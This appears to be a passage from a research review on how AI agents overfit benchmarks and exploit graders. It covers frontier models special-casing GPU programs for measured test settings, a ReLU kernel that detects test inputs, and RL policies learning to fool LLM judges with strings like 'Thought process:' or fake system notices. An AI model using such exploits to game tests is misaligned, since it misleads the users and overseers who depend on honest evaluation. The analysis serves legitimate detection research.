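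The prompt for the sentiment data named a standard pre-trained language model and gave a learning rate, a batch size and a few other settings. For the language model, the summarising agent invented a dense shorthand to fit a whole network design into 64 tokens.

The fresh agents reproduced 38 of 41 improvements from 32-token prompts and the same number from 64-token prompts. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. A reproduction counted as successful if the original agent's result was at most 5% better in relative terms, which was a lenient criterion on some datasets. On the sentiment data, fresh agents with an empty prompt reached 91.1% accuracy, and the final model in the one-bit experiment reached 94.3%. On the income data, the figures were 79.2% and 81.9%. Both relative differences are below 4%, so an empty prompt would probably have passed on either dataset. The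 gene-expression data provide a stricter test, because an empty prompt reached only 61.8% there and the final one-bit model reached 74.9%. The short prompts reproduced all four improvements on that dataset.

A short prompt gives a weaker formal guarantee than one-bit feedback. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token prompt can carry up to about 530 bits, compared with 24 bits for the longest transcripts in the table. With 5,000 validation items, 530 bits would allow an error of about 19 points. The guarantee also covers only the fresh agent's model. A close match suggests that the original strategy was simple too, but does not prove that the original model's accuracy is right.

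### Agents with direct access to the validation data

The short-description explanation predicts that if an agent's advantage comes from the particular validation items, a fresh agent without those items should not be able to reproduce it. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and labels and told them that their only goal was to maximise the validation score. For several datasets, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. For example, they cut the CIFAR-10 validation set from 5,000 images to 200.

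The agents soon trained on the validation data. Some fine-tuned a finished model on it, and others mixed it into the training set. In 38 of 102 improvements, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result in relative terms. Fresh agents with 128-token prompts failed to reproduce any of these 38 within the 5% criterion, so the check flagged all of them. It also wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

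This was an easy test, as Bertran and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could read the labels, so they did not have to extract anything from the replies, and the fresh agents could not train on data they did not have. Overfitting through replies may be harder to catch. The 400 replies in the majority-vote attack would fit into about 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, leaving some room in a 32-token prompt for instructions on how to use them. A fresh agent could then, in principle, rebuild the overfitted vote. None of the agents tried anything like this.

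### Knowledge from pre-training

All these guarantees assume that the agent learns about the validation set only through the replies or the prompt. But most of the datasets are public, and the language model may have memorised parts of them during pre-training. Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that memorisation explains their results. The agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best model. The fresh agents also did worse when the prompts were too short, but they would not have needed the prompts if they had remembered the solutions. On ImageNet, the researchers also banned pre-trained image models. They accept that this evidence is not conclusive, and suggest repeating the test on data collected after the language model was trained.

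General knowledge of machine learning could cause a similar problem. Unlike the sleeping referee of Arora and Zhang, the fresh agent knows techniques that became popular partly because they worked on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For these benchmarks, the validation and holdout sets were two halves of the same standard test set, so adaptation to that test set would raise both scores equally and leave no gap between them. The new test sets of Recht and colleagues are better evidence on this point, because the models they tested were built before the new images were labeled.

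### When the improvement is an exploit

Replacing numerical scores with a single bit did not measurably hurt the agents' performance, and it reduced the possible overfitting from about 21 points to under 5 in the example above. This may not hold for tasks where progress comes in very small steps, since each step would be hard to tell from noise.

But if one bit is enough to guide a search towards better models, it may also be enough to guide one towards a grader flaw, because the reply is "improved" whenever the score rises, whatever the reason. An agent with a 2% chance of trying a particular exploit in each submission would have a 64% chance of trying it at least once in 50 submissions. A single "improved" would then give it reason to keep the change. Bertran and colleagues did not test this. Their graders computed standard measures such as accuracy, with no added flaws.

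Neither of their two checks would detect such an exploit. The transcript bound covers only overfitting, and the reproduction test would probably pass the exploit because many exploits are easy to describe. For example, the printed-text trick that fooled Ray's code checker takes only a few words to explain.

When agents run by Hambardzumyan and colleagues wrote their own evaluation code, one bug produced perfect validation scores however the data were split, and the run made no further progress. A one-bit grader with the same bug would return "improved" once and then "not improved" for every honest solution, since nothing can beat a perfect score.

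## Language models speeding up GPU programs against a fixed benchmark

A search loop can also produce programs that are fast only on the settings in its benchmark. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three frontier models from spring 2026 (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) rewrite programs for graphics processors (GPUs) to run faster. The loop resembled the research agents' loop, but it scored each program on only three test settings instead of thousands of validation items. Gallego did not prompt the models to game the score.

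The 22 tasks form two suites in Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs. Ten are scientific calculations from Gallego's *Metal-Sci* (2026), such as simulating waves or molecules, and the other twelve are cryptographic. Each task has a correct starting program, three measured settings and one hidden setting. A setting fixes values such as the size of the problem or the prime number the arithmetic uses. The program can read these values when it runs, and the task text calls for code that works in general.

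In each round, the model received the task text, the best program so far and the results of its last attempt, and wrote a new version. The benchmark compiled the program, checked its output and timed it on the measured settings. The score was the geometric mean of three speeds, each as a share of what the hardware could achieve, and a single wrong output made it zero. A new version replaced the old one only if it scored higher. After 10 to 15 rounds, or 25 on one task, Gallego ran the best program once on the hidden setting.

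### Sixteen wins that did not carry over

Of 65 runs, 53 ended with a program at least 5% faster than the original on the measured settings. In 16 of these 53 wins (30%), the program was less than 5% faster on the hidden setting or gave a wrong result there. Opus failed on the hidden setting in 6 of its 19 wins, Gemini in 4 of 17 and GPT-5.5 in 6 of 17. These numbers are too small to rank the models. Gemini looked the most reliable on the scientific suite, with no failures in six wins, but it had four failures in eleven wins on the cryptographic tasks.

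Gallego sorted the failures by cause. The table gives one case of each type, with speeds relative to the starting program. It includes four wins that passed the hidden test only because the task text had revealed the hidden setting.

| Cause | Wins | Example | Measured speed | Hidden speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned only for the measured settings | 9 | Sumcheck, Opus | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Wrong on a setting never run in the search | 2 | Random sampling, Opus | 10.6× | wrong result |
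| Special case for a disclosed hidden setting | 4 (passed) | Kyber, GPT-5.5 | 3.92× | 4.08× |
| Method suited only to the measured sizes or data | 3 | Bucket sums, Gemini | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| Real gain with no room to show | 2 | Wave simulation, Opus | 1.26× | 1.00× |

In 12 of the 16 failures, the program ran at 0.88 to 1.02 times the original speed on the hidden setting, so a user would have lost the promised speedup but little else. Of the other four, two slowed to 0.34 and 0.23 times the original speed, and two gave wrong results. Some programs passed the 5% threshold despite losing much of their speedup on the hidden setting. One Opus program was 44 times faster on the measured settings but 4.8 times faster on the hidden one.

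### How each type of failure arose

Sumcheck is a protocol that lets one party prove the value of a very long sum. In this task, the program multiplies d tables of numbers entry by entry, and every measured setting had d = 2. In round 4, Opus added a separate branch for d = 2, which it called "the benchmark case". The branch needs only three multiplications per pair of entries and no loop. Any other d goes to general code that the search never timed. The program ran at 0.90 times the original speed in the hidden setting, which had d = 3 and a different prime.

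The task text had forbidden building such values into the program as constants. Opus complied by having the program read d at run time and test whether it was 2. GPT-5.5's sumcheck program was 10.1 times faster on the measured settings and 4.28 times faster on the hidden one, so Opus could have scored well without neglecting the other values of d.

A program can be over-tuned to a benchmark without branching on its settings. In another task, Opus sped up a multiplication routine with a small lookup table for each thread. In the measured mode, each thread used the routine three times, and the program ran 2.10 times faster. In the hidden mode, each thread used it 15 times, which overfilled the GPU's fastest memory and cut the speed to 0.34 times the original. Searching the code for tests on setting values would not have caught the over-tuning.

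The random-sampling program draws samples from a distribution with d dimensions. Opus wrote versions for the three measured values of d, which were 8, 16 and 32, and used the 32-dimension version for any other d. When d was 24, the hidden value, the program processed 32 entries where the data had only 24, so the samples were wrong.

The other wrong result looks more like an ordinary bug. A cryptographic program by Gemini was 36.5 times faster on the measured settings, but its branch for one prime contained a constant that was too large by 5 in about 9.2 billion. No measured setting used that prime, so the search could not detect the mistake. GPT-5.5 got the same constant right, and its program ran 27 times faster on the hidden setting.

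Three of the cryptographic task texts accidentally disclosed the hidden setting. For Kyber, an encryption scheme, the text gave the modulus as "3329 or 8380417", where 3329 was used in the measured settings and 8380417 in the hidden one. GPT-5.5 wrote a separate routine for each modulus, so the hidden test ran code written specifically for its modulus. Code that lists the possible values can still be legitimate. On a task with two disclosed data widths, Opus sent both through one well-tuned routine, and its speedup of about 17 times was the same on the hidden width.

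The bucket-sum task sorts points on an elliptic curve into buckets and adds them up. Gemini assigned each bucket to one thread, which works well when the points are spread evenly. In the hidden setting, one bucket received about 38% of the points, so one thread did much of the work while others waited. A branch could not detect this change without much extra computation, because the change was in the data rather than in a parameter.

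In the remaining type, nothing was wrong with the program. On the hidden size of the wave simulation, both the original program and Opus's new one already ran at 97% of the hardware limit.

### Removing the hidden setting from the task text

To test whether disclosure caused the special cases, Gallego reran the three affected tasks with all three models, once with the original text and once with the hidden setting removed from the text. The hidden test stayed the same.

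With the original text, four of the nine winning programs had a branch for the hidden setting. Without the disclosure, all four branches disappeared, and no unusual constants such as 8380417 appeared. GPT-5.5 wrote one new branch that matched a hidden value, a data width of 32 bytes, but the model could guess that width because it is a published standard. It tuned the program for a range of widths, and the gain carried over in full.

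The disclosure's effect on hidden scores is less clear. Seven of nine programs passed the hidden test with the disclosure and eight of nine without it. Gallego emphasises GPT-5.5's Kyber program, which fell from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 times when the text no longer named the modulus. But on the same task, Gemini rose from 0.54 to 2.17, and Opus went from a wrong result to 2.29. With one run per condition, chance could explain all three changes. The experiment is better evidence that disclosure leads to special cases than that it raises hidden scores.

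### The limit on inflation after k bits

Gallego also works out how far feedback could inflate a benchmark score in the worst case, using the same transcript count that limits overfitting on a leaderboard but with test configurations in place of test labels.

Suppose a benchmark draws N configurations independently from a distribution and reports a program's average score on them. The program's true score is its average over the whole distribution. Scores lie within a range of width B, and the benchmark's replies total at most k bits.

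The count covers every program the model could submit, which is at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ across all possible transcripts, including the starting program. Whatever strategy the model follows, with probability at least 1 − β no program's measured score exceeds its true score by more than

B√(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β))/(2N))

Gallego's example has ten rounds, three configurations and a risk of 5%. If each round reveals one bit, then k = 10 and the margin is

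B√((11 × 0.693 + 3.00)/6) ≈ 1.33B

This is more than the whole range of possible scores, so the benchmark certifies nothing. A margin of 0.1B would take about 530 configurations.

The real loop gave much more feedback. Gallego counts three 64-bit numbers per round, or 1,920 bits in ten rounds, which raises the requirement to about 67,000 configurations. This count overstates the feedback, because each speed was shown to only about four digits, or some 13 bits. The table includes this lower estimate, which leaves out error messages. It also includes the case of a single program chosen without any feedback.

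| Feedback over ten rounds | Bits | Margin with 3 configurations | Configurations for a margin of 0.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one program fixed in advance | 0 | 0.71B | 150 |
| One bit per round | 10 | 1.33B | about 530 |
| Three four-digit speeds per round | about 400 | 6.8B | about 14,000 |
| Three 64-bit numbers per round | 1,920 | 14.9B | about 67,000 |

The first row shows that three configurations would be far too few even without feedback.

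The theorem also does not strictly cover these benchmarks. Gallego chose the settings by hand instead of drawing them at random, and the hidden ones often differ in kind from the measured ones. The benchmark takes a geometric mean, whereas the theorem uses an ordinary average. The formula shows how quickly feedback can make a benchmark unreliable, but it does not predict the 30% failure rate.

### An attack by paired comparisons

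The limit is close to the best possible. Gallego proves this with an attack whose only feedback is which of two programs has the higher measured score. The attack requires an assumption called richness: a program can tell which of m equally likely groups its current configuration belongs to, and can raise or lower its score by a fixed amount σ in any group it chooses. GPU programs can often do both, since they can read their settings and then run faster or slower code.

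Suppose a benchmark has 48 configurations that fall into 12 groups. A neutral program scores 50 out of 100 on every configuration, and a branch can change the score to 100 or 0 for any group, so σ is 50 points. The attacker doesn't know how many configurations are in each group.

The attacker first pairs the groups, 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on. To test the first pair, it submits a program that scores 100 in group 1, 0 in group 2 and 50 elsewhere, and compares it with the neutral program. If the benchmark has six configurations from group 1 and three from group 2, the new program scores about 3 points higher, or (6 − 3) × 50/48. From the reply "higher", the attacker learns that group 1 is larger. It tests the other five pairs in the same way and then writes a final program that scores 100 in the larger group of each pair and 0 in the smaller.

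This program's true score is still exactly 50, because all groups are equally likely in the wider distribution. Its measured score is higher by

(σ/N) × (sum of the differences in size within the pairs)

With 48 configurations and 12 groups, the two groups in a pair differ by a little over two configurations on average. Six replies therefore raise the score by about 14 points.

The attack uses k = m/2 comparisons. Gallego proves that it gains at least (σ/8)√(m/N) on average when m is at most N/4. In simulations, it gains about 0.56σ√(m/N), which equals about 0.40B√(k/N) when σ takes its largest possible value, B/2. The coefficient of 0.40 lies between that of the majority-vote attack on a leaderboard (0.32) and the upper bound for any attack (0.59). Gallego checked the theory in the proof assistant Lean, assuming two standard inequalities without proving them.

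The attack compares every program with the same neutral one, whereas the actual loop compares each new program with the best so far. This difference hardly matters, because the loop also reports scores, and the model can work out any comparison from those.

The theorem shows that a successful attack exists, not that a language model will find it, although Gallego describes the theory as a proof that such gaming is inevitable. The models also didn't need paired comparisons, because they already had the measured settings. GPT-5.5's justification for one special case was that "the benchmark sizes are already known". The feedback therefore only had to show whether a special case made the program faster, which took four rounds for the sumcheck branch.

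### Hidden settings that a model can list

A hidden setting offers little protection if it comes from a short list that the model can guess. Kyber-style programs use only a few standard moduli, including 3329, 12289 and 8380417. A model could write a branch for each one and so handle the hidden modulus without finding out which one the test uses. If the hidden setting is a problem size drawn from 100,000 equally likely values, ten branches have only a 0.01% chance of including it.

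Gallego turns this into a bound for programs that recognise settings only by exact value. Suppose a program names at most L values, and the most likely value has probability μ. The average inflation is then at most

2σL√(μ/N)

With 2,048 configurations, 128 named values and μ = 1/100,000, this limit is 0.018σ. In simulations, the paired-comparison attack gains about 0.14σ, about eight times the limit, if the distribution has only 128 equally likely values.

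The bound does not cover programs that respond to ranges of values, such as all sizes above 1,000. In one of Gallego's simulations, the setting had 25,600 equally likely values and the attacker received 50 bits. Naming single values gained 0.017σ√(k/N), while sorting the values into equally likely ranges gained 0.79σ√(k/N). Large random sets of hidden values therefore stop a model from listing the values, but not from overfitting to broader patterns. The bucket-sum failures came from such a pattern, and only a change in the data exposed them.

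The runs include both successful and unsuccessful guesses. In the random-sampling task, GPT-5.5 added a version for 24 dimensions to those for 8, 16 and 32, and 24 happened to be the hidden value. Its program also had a general version for other dimensions, so its success did not depend on the guess alone. On two grid simulations, GPT-5.5 wrote special code for sizes that are powers of two, and this was revealed by the hidden sizes of 192 and 1,536, which are not.

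But a model may also fail to cover an obvious next value. In a task on Fourier transforms, the measured sizes were 32, 64 and 128, and the hidden size was 256. GPT-5.5 wrote fast code for the three measured sizes and used a much slower method for all others. Gallego reported in the earlier paper that the program was 2.95 times faster than the original on the measured sizes but ran at 0.23 times the original's speed on the hidden one.

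A hidden test also has to measure speed as well as correctness, because a test of correctness alone would have passed eight of the nine programs that were tuned only for the measured settings. Those eight gave correct results on the hidden setting but ran more slowly than the original program.

### How firm the 30% figure is

All runs used a single chip, the Apple M1 Pro, and each model attempted each task once. Treating the 53 wins as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 44% for the failure rate, but the wins are not fully independent because the models worked on the same tasks.

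Gallego repeated three Opus runs. In the sumcheck task, Opus did not add the special case for d = 2 again, but it tuned the arithmetic only for the measured prime, and the program again ran at 0.89 times the original speed on the hidden setting. In the multiplication task, the new run produced no improvement. The third program's gains held on the hidden setting, as they had the first time.

Timing noise affects the mild failures most. In the scientific suite, speeds on a single hidden setting could shift by tens of percentage points between sessions, so Gallego remeasured all the programs in one session.

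Some of the causes are also a matter of judgement. Gallego used one language model to classify the cases and a second to grade them without access to the first model's results. The two agreed on 15 of 21 cases. The second model classified two of the three failures from an unsuitable method as harmless noise. If it was right, 12 of the 53 wins (23%) failed for a reason other than noise or hardware limits.

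The other 37 wins (70%) passed the hidden test. Four of these relied on a disclosed setting, and excluding them leaves 33, or 62% of all wins. Some of these gains persisted under large changes. On a task that multiplies and adds points on an elliptic curve, an Opus program was 2.70 times faster on the measured curve and 2.71 times faster on a different one.

Tuning a program for known settings can also be good engineering. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *KernelBench-Verified* that fast GPU code often depends on fixed sizes, which let the compiler plan memory use and unroll loops in advance. By their standard, a program that is unusually fast at one size and correct at all others would be legitimate. Gallego's tasks explicitly asked for general code, so neglecting some settings was a fault there, but the sumcheck program would have served users who only needed d = 2.

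Zhang and colleagues count a program as an exploit if it relies on the values in the test data. They asked seven models, including the three in Gallego's study, to write programs for a set of GPU problems without any feedback between attempts. One problem was ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test data contained no negative numbers, so the correct output was the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned the input unchanged if it had the exact dimensions of the test input, and ran correct code otherwise. The benchmark scored the program as 374 times faster than PyTorch, the standard machine learning library.

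Reversing the sign of the data exposed the trick, which testing other dimensions would not have done. Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that kept the dimensions and changed the values. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model's program passed the original test and failed a hidden one, although some of these failures were ordinary numerical errors. A further review of 453 fast programs that passed the hidden tests found four exploits. All four disappeared when the researchers removed the test inputs and settings from the prompt and had the models write new programs.

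Other work reports similar exploits. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found two in their own results. One was a program that scored 283 times the normal speed but wrote only 0.3% of its output. On GSO, another benchmark for speeding up code, *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* classed 30% of solutions as reward hacks and found that 18% of attempts were exploits that passed the tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that current agents still hard-code solutions to tests.

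The ReLU exploit weakens Gallego's claim that selection pressure causes the gaming, because GPT-5.5 wrote it before receiving any bits from the grader. It could do so because the prompt included the code that generated the test data. Gallego also ran no comparison without selection.

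## Training against a language-model judge

An exploit that a policy uses once in a hundred attempts can become its usual answer if training rewards it often enough. Lyu and colleagues made the most direct count so far of how many rewards this takes. Their grader was a language model that compared each mathematics answer with a reference solution and judged it correct or incorrect.

Language-model judges sometimes accept text that contains no solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening phrase such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and a 72-billion-parameter judge kept accepting them. In a later test on questions from many subjects, that judge accepted "Thought process:" alone 67% of the time, compared with 29% for GPT-4o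 and 0.5% for Claude 4.

Such tests show what a judge accepts, but not which pattern a policy will exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy twice, once with a small reasoning model as judge and once with the same model after extra training in checking answers. Both judges accepted many empty answers in tests. The policy learned to exploit only the judge with extra training, using single symbols and gibberish, even though that judge was more accurate on ordinary answers.

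### Exposure

A policy can only pick up a pattern that it produces and the judge rewards, so Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates. Let p be the pattern's base rate, f the judge's false-positive rate for it, and N the number of answers per training step. Then

exposure = N × p × f

is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training.

In one of their runs, the starting policy answered with a lone opening brace 2.46% of the time, and the judge accepted it on 69% of problems. The policy wrote only "Thought process:" 0.66% of the time, and the judge accepted it on 86% of problems. With 256 answers per step, the exposure (the expected number of rewarded answers per step) was 4.3 for the brace and 1.5 for the phrase. The policy should therefore adopt the brace first, even though the judge accepts the phrase at a higher rate, and it did. The average wait for the first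 rewarded brace, 1/(pf), is 59 answers, less than a quarter of one step.

### Seeding patterns at known rates

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (1.5 billion parameters), solved mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Lyu and colleagues took 13 patterns from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. Besides the brace and "Thought process:", the patterns include the single word "True", a fake system notice and an unsupported claim that the answer is correct.

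Before fine-tuning, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 answers matched one of the 14 patterns, so even a judge that accepted every match would give a total exposure below 0.03. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by pattern strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They trained three such policies and rotated the percentages so that every pattern appeared once at each level. This separated the base rate from the false-positive rate. In ordinary training the two can rise together, for example when a judge more readily accepts a format that the policy already produces often.

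They measured both factors before training. For the base rates, they sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy on hard problems and another 4,000 on easy ones. For the false-positive rates, they submitted each pattern to each judge on 471 problems.

Each main run then lasted 300 steps. In each step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of 256 answers, or 76,800 over the run. The judge's verdict was the only reward. Four judges graded 24 of the 36 main runs, half on hard problems and half on easy ones. Three other judges graded nine more runs on hard problems, to test whether the results carried over to different judges. In the last three runs, the policy had the same fine-tuning but no seeded patterns.

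### The pattern that takes hold first

An exploit took hold in 12 of the 33 seeded runs, where taking hold means a lasting rise of five percentage points. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the false-positive rate multiplied by the base rate. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in six runs, the highest base rate in two, and neither in five.

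The false-positive rate alone is still a good guide to which patterns are at risk. Lyu and colleagues compared exploited and unexploited patterns across the 24 runs with the first four judges. The exploited pattern had the higher exposure in 97.4% of these comparisons and the higher false-positive rate in 93.7%. Exposure has a clearer advantage in predicting which of several risky patterns the policy exploits first. The evidence for this is weaker than 12 independent runs would provide, because all 12 runs started from the same three fine-tuned policies.

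Exposure also helps explain the result of Huang and colleagues. The specially trained judge accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems, while the version without that training accepted it on 13%. With the same starting policies and hard problems, Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation in all three runs against the specially trained judge and in one of three against the other version. Of those last three runs, only the one with exploitation had a highest exposure above 1.92, the lowest level at which any pattern took hold in the main runs.

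Higher exposure also led to earlier onset. In the 12 runs, the onset step t was related to the exposure x roughly by

t ≈ 280/x^1.03

so a pattern with an exposure of 2 takes hold around step 140 and one with an exposure of 4 around step 67. A relationship close to 1/x is what one would expect if an exploit takes hold after a fixed number of rewards. The actual number ranged from 234 to 804 in the main runs, so it was fixed only in a loose sense. The winning patterns also collected rewards faster than their initial exposure implied, by a factor of 1.2 to 2.6, because training made them more frequent along the way.

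The threshold for onset is low enough that a pattern could pass it while the policy still answered most problems normally. The range of 234 to 804 rewards is therefore the point at which the policy starts using an exploit regularly, and it takes more rewards for the exploit to dominate the policy's output.

### Ten runs predicted in advance

Before training, Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions for ten further runs. In six of these runs, they seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern and a single factor predicted the other. The patterns included a claim of authority (that "advanced algorithms" had shown the answer was correct) and an empty explanation (a statement that a proof exists, without the proof).

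| First exploit | Base rate | False-positive rate | Exposure | Other pattern's exposure | Predicted onset, with 90% window | Actual onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 1.35 | 82 (44–153) | 60 |
| Claim of authority | 2.16% | 61% | 3.37 | 0.89 | 81 (43–151) | 50 |
| Lone brace | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 1.46 | 62 (33–117) | 40 |
| Lone brace | 2.58% | 69% | 4.55 | 1.24 | 59 (32–111) | 40 |
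| Empty explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 1.43 | 84 (45–158) | 60 |
| Empty explanation | 1.59% | 90% | 3.66 | 1.55 | 74 (40–139) | 50 |

Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs. In the first four, the judge accepted the other pattern more often. In the last two, the policy produced the other pattern, a fake system notice, more often, but the judge accepted it on only 30% of problems. Every onset fell inside its predicted window, although each came earlier than the central prediction. The first exploit in each run was rewarded between 378 and 670 times before onset, which is within the range of the main runs, but these rewards accumulated faster.

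In the other four runs, Lyu and colleagues simulated a patch by repeating earlier runs with a rule that rejected one of the patterns outright. The first exploit could be correctly identified from exposure in three of the four runs, and from the false-positive rate alone in none. Blocking the pattern that had originally dominated delayed the first onset by only 10 steps (2,560 answers) in one run and 20 steps (5,120 answers) in another before a different pattern took hold.

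In the run where exposure failed, it favoured the fake system notice. The judge accepted the notice 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of all the starting policy's answers. The notice therefore received little more reward than an average answer, and its share did not grow. Exposure missed this because it counts rewards but does not measure how much each one changes the policy.

### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

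In the main runs, exploits took hold only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None took hold on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, even with an exposure of 9.4. Lyu and colleagues could match 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems. An exploit took hold only on the hard problems in seven of these pairs, and only on the easy problems in none.

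The explanation lies in how GRPO weights rewards. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers to a problem, and each accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and each rejected answer 0. The mean reward is q, so an accepted answer lies 1 − q above it. The squared deviations of all eight answers add up to

8q(1 − q)² + 8(1 − q)q² = 8q(1 − q)

The sample standard deviation divides this sum by 7 before taking the square root. The weight of an accepted answer in the update, called its advantage, is therefore

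(1 − q)/√(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

If the judge accepts only the exploit on a hard problem, q = 1/8 and the exploit's advantage is 2.47. If the judge also accepts five other answers, q = 6/8 and the advantage falls to 0.54. The same reward pushes the policy towards the exploit 4.6 times as hard in the first case.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, divide the sum by 8 instead of 7, which makes every advantage 7% larger and leaves the comparison unchanged. They prove that the size of a group's total update is proportional to √(k(8 − k))/8 when the judge accepts k answers. This factor is 0.33 for one accepted answer and 0.43 for six. Hard problems therefore do not produce larger updates overall, but when the judge accepts only one answer, that answer receives the entire push instead of sharing it with others.

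In the first ten steps of the actual runs, the three exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. At those rates, the formula gives an accepted exploit an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. If acceptances were independent, an exploit would be the only accepted answer in about one in five hard groups, with q at 20%, and about one in 1,300 easy groups, with q at 64%.

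Rejected exploits also affect training. When the judge accepts six of eight answers, a rejected answer has an advantage of −1.62, three times the size of an accepted answer's advantage. When the judge accepts only one, a rejected answer's advantage is −0.35. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, a pattern gains in proportion to f − q, the difference between its acceptance rate and the average. The specially trained judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, which is far above the average acceptance rate on hard problems but only about equal to it on easy ones.

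Multiplying this average advantage by the base rate gives a refined score. Like exposure, it identified the first exploit in all 12 main runs and in the six runs with two seeded patterns, but it better predicted that the patterns on easy problems would stay rare. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a similar finding by other researchers, who built flaws into a checker. When the checker wrongly passed answers containing the word "python", the policy's accuracy on arithmetic ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When a flaw worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

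*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls the extra weight on some problems a "question-level difficulty bias" and attributes it to the division by the standard deviation. Leaving out that division would reduce the difference between hard and easy problems but not remove it. An accepted exploit would then have an advantage of 1 − q, which Lyu and colleagues put at 0.77 to 0.81 on hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones.

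Exploits took hold only on the hard problems, where a reply carried 0.70 to 0.78 bits at the acceptance rates above, compared with 0.91 to 0.96 bits on the easy ones. This is the opposite of what would be expected if more informative replies made exploits easier to find. However, the hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of two datasets, so difficulty was not the only difference between them.

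### From rewards to bits

Lyu and colleagues count rewards, not bits, so this conversion to bits is an independent estimate from their figures. It uses a separate test run with a judge they built to accept every answer without a boxed result. Exploitation began at step 150, after about 300 accepted exploits. By then the policy had submitted 38,400 answers (150 steps × 256 answers per step), and about one in 128, or 0.8%, was an accepted exploit.

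Suppose someone marks each answer as either an accepted exploit or anything else. The whole record then carries at most

38,400 × H(1/128) ≈ 38,400 × 0.066 ≈ 2,500 bits

or a little over 300 bytes. This is an upper limit because it treats the accepted exploits as evenly spread over the run. If they became more frequent towards the end, the record was more predictable and carried less.

At a constant rate of one in 128, the policy produces its first such answer after 128 answers on average, or half a training step, and the entropy of that wait is about 8 bits. Adoption took about 300 times as much feedback because the policy had to collect about 300 rewards instead of one.

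The six runs with two seeded patterns give similar totals. The winning pattern in each run received 378 to 670 rewards across 10,240 to 15,360 answers, which is at most 2,300 to 4,000 bits by the same formula. These runs reached onset in far fewer answers than the test run, but each answer was more likely to be a rewarded exploit.

The estimate leaves out what the judge's replies conveyed about ordinary answers. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) points out that with yes/no rewards, k answers to a problem provide at most k bits of useful signal, and less if the outcomes are predictable. If a judge accepted 20% of all answers, its 38,400 replies could carry about 28,000 bits. The record of accepted exploits would then amount to less than a tenth of that.

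The policy does not need to store 2,500 bits to change its behaviour. Morris and colleagues trained a model with about 7 billion parameters to 91% accuracy on GSM8K by adjusting only 13 numbers (208 bits), and an exploit such as outputting a lone brace is much simpler than solving word problems. Learning it probably takes hundreds of rewards because GRPO changes the policy only slightly at each step. A person who saw the judge accept the brace a few times would know that it works. The bit count therefore depends on the training method and its settings, and a higher learning rate could well lower it.

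### Later takeovers by other patterns

Exposure predicts the first exploit, but a different one may dominate by the end of the run. In three of the four two-pattern runs where the first exploit was a claim of authority or a lone brace, the other seeded pattern took hold 10, 20 or 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300. The later patterns had initial exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46, but the judge accepted them more often than the ones they replaced.

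The rule that a pattern gains in proportion to f − q explains this. In the runs with the claim of authority, the judge at first accepted about 22% of answers. The false-positive rates of the claim (61%) and the empty explanation (90%) were both well above that average, and the claim collected more rewards because the policy produced it more often. Once the claim filled most of each group, the average acceptance rate rose towards 61%. The claim then gained almost nothing from being accepted, while the explanation was still well above average and kept becoming more common.

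This can happen only if the policy still produces the better exploit now and then. In one of the two runs with the claim of authority, the explanation disappeared from the policy's answers before it could benefit, and the claim remained dominant.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare group-normalised training to natural selection. Types of answer that score above average become more common, and one type usually takes over. In their model, correct answers take over on any problem the policy can sometimes solve, as long as the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Judges accept nearly all correct answers, so by this reasoning no exploit should have taken over in Lyu and colleagues' runs.

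The model treats each problem separately, however, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. A lone brace can earn rewards on any problem, unlike a correct answer, which earns a reward only on its own. In the six runs with two patterns, the exploit took hold before the policy had worked through the hard training set, since 60 steps used only 1,920 of the 2,229 problems. The policy had had little chance to learn individual solutions by then, but the same exploit had already succeeded hundreds of times.

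### Exploits without seeding

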